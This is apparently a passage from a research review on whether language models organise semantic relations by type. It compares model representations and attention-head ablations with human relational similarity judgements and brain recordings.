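All three models had also been through post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for its flagship models. The study therefore shows that the arrangement can exist in models that Cowley and colleagues did not train on relation labels, but not that pretraining alone produced it. *Olmo 3* (2025) makes it possible to test the effect of pretraining alone, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage, including the 32-billion-parameter base model. Qwen3-32B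 has no public base model.

### Whether models use the shared arrangement

Cowley and colleagues suggest that models keep related domains in similar arrangements because a simple map can then convert one into the other. They did not test this explanation, and they say it would need evidence about the model's circuits. They point to one case where such evidence exists.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines, and represents each quantity along its own curve. In the residual stream, directions for matching values on the two curves have a cosine of at most about 0.25. One attention head multiplies the two sets of vectors by its learned matrices, after which the best matches have a cosine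 of almost 1. The head aligns each count with a slightly greater width, so it responds strongly when the line is nearly full.

Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the part of the hidden state that represents the character count with its average for a different count, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. A model can therefore use two curves that lie in mostly different directions once an attention head rotates one onto the other. But both curves here represent numbers of characters, which the model must compare to predict line breaks in ordinary text, while it may never need to compare food with ideas in this way.

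### Small transformers that learn analogies

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models from scratch, which let them watch an alignment form. Their data contain two sets of ten invented entities, and each entity in the first set has a counterpart in the second. Every ordered pair in the first set has one of 10,000 relation labels, and the matching pair in the second set has the same label. The models also learned statements that link an entity to its counterpart through a special token, *f*. The researchers withheld a tenth of these links and tested whether the models could infer them from the matching relations.

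They measured alignment by Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of entity *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for counterparts and 0 for all other pairs. The energy is low when counterparts are close together.

The models first memorised the training facts, then learned to combine two relations in a chain, and only later completed the withheld links. The energy had fallen substantially before this last ability appeared. The step from each entity to its counterpart also came to resemble the vector for *f*, so the model could find the counterpart by addition:

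$$e_t \approx e_s + f$$

This alignment depended on the data and the training settings. Models trained with only 100 relation labels never learned the analogy, while those trained with 1,000 learned it and then gradually lost it as the energy rose again. Moderate weight decay helped, but strong weight decay prevented learning. A four-layer model showed little alignment under the default settings, although deeper models did the task well at other learning rates. When the researchers replaced some of the copied labels at random, accuracy fell steadily, which suggests that the models relied on the matching relations.

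The ability appeared after the energy fell and faded as the energy rose, but the researchers did not alter the embeddings to test whether the alignment causes the ability. The default experiment has only ten links, so withholding a tenth leaves one test link per run, though larger versions with 100 entities also succeeded.

Dirichlet energy measures a stricter property than the arrangement Cowley and colleagues tested. If one set were an exact copy of the other rotated into a different plane, their arrangements would match perfectly, but the energy could still be high. The energy can also fall just because all the embeddings shrink. In these small models, the constant step along *f* means that matching moves are parallel as well as similarly arranged. The same is true of the analogies of Mikolov and colleagues, but not of Gemma's temperature vectors.

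Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same process in pretrained models by putting a small version of the task in a prompt. Gemma-2-2B gave the correct entity a probability of 74%, and the energy fell in the later layers as that probability rose. This alignment forms while the model processes the prompt, whereas the one Cowley and colleagues found is present from layer 0, in texts that never compare the two domains.

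Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove a related result for a simplified transformer. If two entities share one property and the model learns a second property for only one of them, training on all the facts together gives the entities nearly identical internal vectors, and the second property transfers to the other entity. Training in sequence also produces this transfer if the model learns the shared property first, but not if it learns it last. In the proof, the second phase of training updates only the final layer, so it can't align the entities' vectors if the first phase did not. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, although Xu and colleagues report broadly similar results in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

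### Arrangement without clustering, and clustering without arrangement

A model could arrange two domains identically without grouping relations by type. Suppose *wheel*, *car* and *vehicle* lie along a bent line in one plane, and *petal*, *flower* and *plant* lie along an identical line in another plane at right angles to it. In each domain, the part-whole move and the taxonomic move are 60° apart, a cosine distance of 0.5. Across the two domains, the part-whole moves are at a distance of 1 from each other, as are the taxonomic moves. Moves within a domain are therefore closer together than moves of the same type, and the RSA score for relation type is −0.5.

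Under neural collapse, the differences among part-whole pairs shrink towards zero, leaving little internal arrangement to compare. Training like Gawin's could therefore raise the clustering score while erasing a shared arrangement within each type.

Cowley and colleagues' data show both patterns. Water and temperature clearly share an arrangement but have almost no shared direction. Among the professions, most arrangements did not match significantly, but matching moves such as *doctor* → *patient* and *lawyer* → *client* pointed in more similar directions than chance would predict in all ten comparisons. These moves are instances of the same relation, so the professions bear more directly on Gawin's question than the temperatures or metaphors do. The similarity may still come from the kinds of concept involved. For example, the move from a practitioner to a venue always goes from a person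 to a place, and Gemma could represent that difference without representing the relation between them.

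## Comparison with human judgements and brain recordings

A hypothesis matrix of 0s and 1s depends on the researcher's list of relation types. It scores hour–seconds and wall–bricks as equally good matches for hotel–lobby because all three are part-whole pairs, and pairs of every other type as equally different. A graded matrix is built from measurements of how similar people judge two relations to be, or how similar their brain responses to the two are. If a model's distances agree with such a matrix, the model's structure resembles one that people recognise, which a match to the researcher's labels cannot show.

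### Measuring how alike people find relations

Ichien, Lu and Holyoak (2022), in *Predicting Patterns of Similarity Among Abstract Semantic Relations*, built graded matrices in two experiments, with 95 and 94 participants. Each experiment used 27 word pairs from three relation types, with three subtypes per type and three pairs per subtype. Participants arranged up to 20 pairs at a time inside a circle on a screen, placing pairs with similar relations close together. The program then showed them further selections, favouring pairs for which there was least evidence, and combined the results into 351 distances between word pairs. Repeating the task with different selections also helps because a flat screen cannot show more than three items equally far apart.

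The table shows average distances from the second experiment.

| Relation type | Example of the subtype | Same subtype | Other subtypes of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class inclusion (taxonomic) | weapon–spear | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| | tool–hammer | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| | furniture–chairs | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Part-whole | hour–seconds | 0.017 | 0.051 |
| | hotel–lobby | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| | wall–bricks | 0.040 | 0.049 |
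| Space–time | mine–coal | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| | bank–river | 0.026 | 0.055 |
| | childhood–toys | 0.016 | 0.055 |

People treated class inclusion as a single relation but clearly separated the part-whole subtypes. Gawin's part-whole type mixes subtypes, including *made-of* pairs such as wall–bricks. A model that organised relations as people do could therefore score lower on Gawin's hypothesis matrix than a model that ignored the subtypes.

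Human matrices can have confounds too. The tightest group in the table consists of childhood–toys, girlhood–dolls and infancy–pacifier, which share a topic as well as a relation. Participants were instructed to judge only the relations, but topic may still have influenced them. People also differed in how sharply they separated the relation types, so the average matrix may not describe any one person well. This sharpness correlated at 0.36 and 0.41 with scores on a test of abstract reasoning.

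### Explicit relation vectors and language models

Ichien and colleagues compared the human matrices with three ways of representing a word pair, all based on word2vec. The first joins the two words' vectors end to end, and the second subtracts one from the other. The third is BART (Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations), which is unrelated to the language model of the same name. BART learns 79 relations from labelled examples and represents each word pair explicitly, as 79 probabilities, one for each relation. It predicted the human judgements best, both for the group and for individual participants.

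In *Predicting Human Judgments of Relational Similarity*, Snefjella, Ichien and colleagues (2022) tested language models on 6,191 comparisons between word pairs. People had rated each comparison from 1 to 7 for how far the two pairs shared a relation. The researchers put each pair into the sentence "A is related to B", standardised the models' vectors and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. They also tested the models on 80 two-choice analogy questions, which people answered correctly 84% of the time.

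| Model | Correlation with ratings | Best layer for ratings | Analogy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.46 | – | 84% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.34 | 28 of 36 | 57.5–80%, depending on layer |
| BERT | 0.27 | 7 of 12 | 60–72.5% |
| RoBERTa | 0.22 | 6 of 12 | 59–74% |

Snefjella and colleagues conclude that human thinking depends on representations that separate relations from the concepts they connect. But BART, unlike the language models, was trained on relation labels, with examples from the same 2012 benchmark as the pairs that people rated. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish the benefit of an explicit format from the benefit of labelled examples. Training BART on the language models' vectors, which the researchers suggest as a next step, would help to tell these two benefits apart.

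The BERT result is also relevant to Gawin's claim about pretraining, which is based on [CLS] vectors. The two studies' scores are on different scales, because one uses graded ratings and the other a 0/1 hypothesis. Still, a correlation of 0.27 for the words' own vectors suggests that pretrained BERT has some relational structure that the [CLS] test did not detect.

Kang, Wu and Lu (*Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, 2026) used the two matrices from Ichien and colleagues to test GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it incomplete analogies that began with a pair such as *tall* and *short*, and compared the outputs of the attention heads in one layer. They repeated the test after adding function vectors, and again after fine-tuning those vectors on a small number of word pairs without changing the model's weights.

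| Condition | Correlation, experiment 1 | Correlation, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 0.423 | 0.611 |
| With function vectors | 0.779 | 0.668 |
| With fine-tuned function vectors | 0.788 | 0.831 |

Only the first row shows GPT-J's structure without intervention. Each function vector represents one relation, so adding the vector that matches a pair's relation would by itself make pairs with the same relation more similar. The researchers derived the original vectors for the benchmark's relations from broad relation types, and fine-tuning then gave each subtype its own vector. This may explain why fine-tuning helped mainly in the second experiment, where people separated the subtypes of two relation types especially clearly.

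The correlation of 0.611 for GPT-J alone is fairly strong evidence that a pretrained model's distances can resemble human judgements of relations. Word class cannot explain the correlation, because every pair in the second experiment consists of two nouns. Shared topics, as in childhood–toys and girlhood–dolls, could explain part of it.

### How much of the agreement is concreteness

Concreteness, the extent to which a word refers to something people can sense, could also produce agreement. Part–whole pairs such as wall–bricks are often concrete, while cause–effect pairs such as injury–pain tend to be less concrete. If people and a model both separated concrete words from abstract ones, their matrices would correlate even if the model represented no relations.

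Studies of single words suggest how large this effect might be. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser et al., 2025) compared 32 language models with human judgements about sets of three words. Even small models could reach human-level agreement, and instruction tuning sometimes raised agreement substantially. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi et al., 2025) used a similar task to examine where such agreement comes from. Forty German speakers picked the odd one out from sets of three nouns, covering all 9,880 sets that can be made from 40 nouns. The researchers treated the two remaining nouns as similar and averaged these choices to build a human dissimilarity matrix.

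They compared this matrix with vectors from five models. For BERT and GPT-2, they used only the input vectors. To remove the effect of concreteness, they used a linear regression to predict each word's vector from its concreteness rating, subtracted the prediction from the vector, and recalculated the RSA score.

The original scores were 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for fastText, 0.37 for the large BERT model, 0.24 for the standard one and 0.14 for GPT-2. Removing concreteness lowered them by 20.6% on average. The largest drop was 26%, for word2vec, whose score fell from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity had much smaller effects, and no significant drop was above 7.6%.

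The average agreement score therefore fell by about a fifth. Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. This is too strong, because something other than concreteness must account for most of the remaining agreement. The drop may also be larger than it would be for ordinary vocabulary, since the researchers chose related nouns that varied widely in concreteness. On the other hand, their regression removes only linear effects, so some of the remaining agreement may still reflect concreteness.

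Researchers could apply the same correction to relation types by predicting each pair's vector from the concreteness of both its words. The correlations for BERT and GPT-J do not include this correction. If agreement with human judgements remained after this correction and a control for topic, the case for relational organisation would be stronger, because human judgements contain gradations that the researcher's labels do not. But it would not show that people and models arrive at the structure in the same way, because language models learn from text written by people and could acquire a human-like pattern from word statistics alone.

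### Relation types in brain recordings

Brain recordings can test whether people represent relation types without being asked to. In *Decoding Abstract Relations*, Dunn, Alfred and colleagues (2026) used RSA to compare brain activity in two tasks. Participants first judged whether words were related in meaning, which didn't depend on the type of relation, and then judged analogies. Both tasks included word pairs with the same types of relation, such as a category and one of its members (fruit–apple, car–sedan).

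Activity in parietal, ventral temporal and anterior temporal regions reflected the relation categories in both tasks, while activity in other regions did so in only one. Dunn and colleagues also trained a classifier on activity from the analogy task and tested it on the first task. The results suggest that the brain represents relations in the same format in both tasks.

This finding makes Gawin's test of BERT on isolated pairs look more reasonable, because people seem to represent relation type even when their task does not require it. However, some of the brain results may have a simpler explanation. Fruit–apple and car–sedan both go from a general word to a specific one, so a region that responded only to generality could also group them.

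*Representations of Semantic Relations in the Human Brain During Active Relation Processing* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) addressed a related confound in earlier brain studies. Those studies had used different objects for different relations, so differences in activity could have come from the objects. Chen and colleagues used the same 60 objects for all six relations: category, part, location, purpose, material and symbol. Six participants each answered over 1,000 questions during functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In each trial, they saw three words, such as *part*, *bicycle* and *wheel*, and indicated whether the relation held.

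The researchers fitted a model, rather than using RSA, to predict activity in each voxel, a small volume of the brain scan, from the type of relation. The model predicted responses to new word combinations throughout much of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex. Like a probe's success, this does not show that relation type dominates the distances between responses. Each relation had its own cue word, such as *part*, so some of the activity may reflect the cued question rather than the relation between the two concepts. The researchers included controls for word meaning, but the effect of a cue that always accompanies one relation is hard to separate from the effect of the relation.

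A follow-up, *Representations of semantic relations in the human cerebral cortex* (Gallant Lab, 2026), reports that most voxels respond preferentially to a single relation, and that the layout of these preferences is consistent across participants. It also reports that relations and concepts are represented in the same brain regions. *Mapping concept and relational semantic representation in the brain* (Bogdan, Howard and colleagues, 2026) found a partial separation. Parietal regions reflected both, while the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia reflected relations but barely concepts.

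Bogdan and colleagues took relational vectors from a language model's residual stream. They tested the vectors against behavioural data from 636 people and then used them for RSA with fMRI data from 60 people. The vectors captured information about the link between a scene and an object, beyond information about each separately. This is evidence that language models represent links between particular concepts, but it does not show that they organise those links by type.

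Brain activity and human judgements can also give different reference matrices. *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* mapped differences between word vectors onto the cortex. The pattern for pairs such as coach–player resembled that for whole–part pairs, although the two relations have no obvious connection. A model could therefore agree with one reference and disagree with the other.

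### Human-like heads and the heads that compute

Agreement between a model's representations and human data cannot show that the model uses the matching structure. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether models use it by disabling attention heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The task involves abstract patterns, not relations between word meanings. For example, *hat hat hat risk hat hat hat* follows the pattern AAABAAA, and the next word is *risk*.

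The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people completed the same eight patterns with icons. Researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. Pinier and colleagues averaged the signals that 17 electrodes at the front of the head recorded after each time the eyes settled on an icon. This gave 28 distances, one for each pair of patterns.

Each attention head received three scores. The brain score is the correlation between the head's distances and the human ones. The concept score measures how well the head groups by pattern, and the patching score measures its causal effect. Both follow the method of Opiełka and colleagues. Brain and patching scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.017 and a maximum of 0.077. Brain and concept scores had an average correlation of 0.10, with a range from −0.20 to 0.33. The correlation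 was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

For each score, the researchers then disabled heads from highest to lowest and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Order of removal | Largest average loss beyond random | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
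| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Similarity to the human recordings was therefore a poor guide to which heads matter most for the answer. Removing the heads most like the recordings still did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. Removing the heads with high concept scores did more damage in all 17. This makes it more plausible that the concept-vector heads for word relations, which Opiełka and colleagues did not disable, also contribute.

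Some heads, called "novelty" heads, attended to the symbol that appears only once. Their attention correlated with human gaze in every model, averaging 0.37, but they contributed little to the answer, and removing them usually did less damage than removing random heads. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the correct answer, so people may look at it because it is unique or because it is the answer.

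The brain score is also noisy. With only 28 distances, a head unrelated to the human data would often score about 0.2 above or below zero by chance. This noise weakens the correlations between the brain score and the other scores, and may account for part of the gap in the removal tests. The EEG signal reflects visual inspection and attention as well as reasoning, so other kinds of recording might match different heads best.

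The same approach could test relations between words. Researchers could rank heads by how well they agree with the 351 distances from one of Ichien and colleagues' experiments, then disable the highest-ranked heads while the model solves analogies with new word pairs. If this reduced accuracy much more than disabling random heads from the same layers, it would be evidence that the model solves analogies using heads whose relational structure resembles people's.
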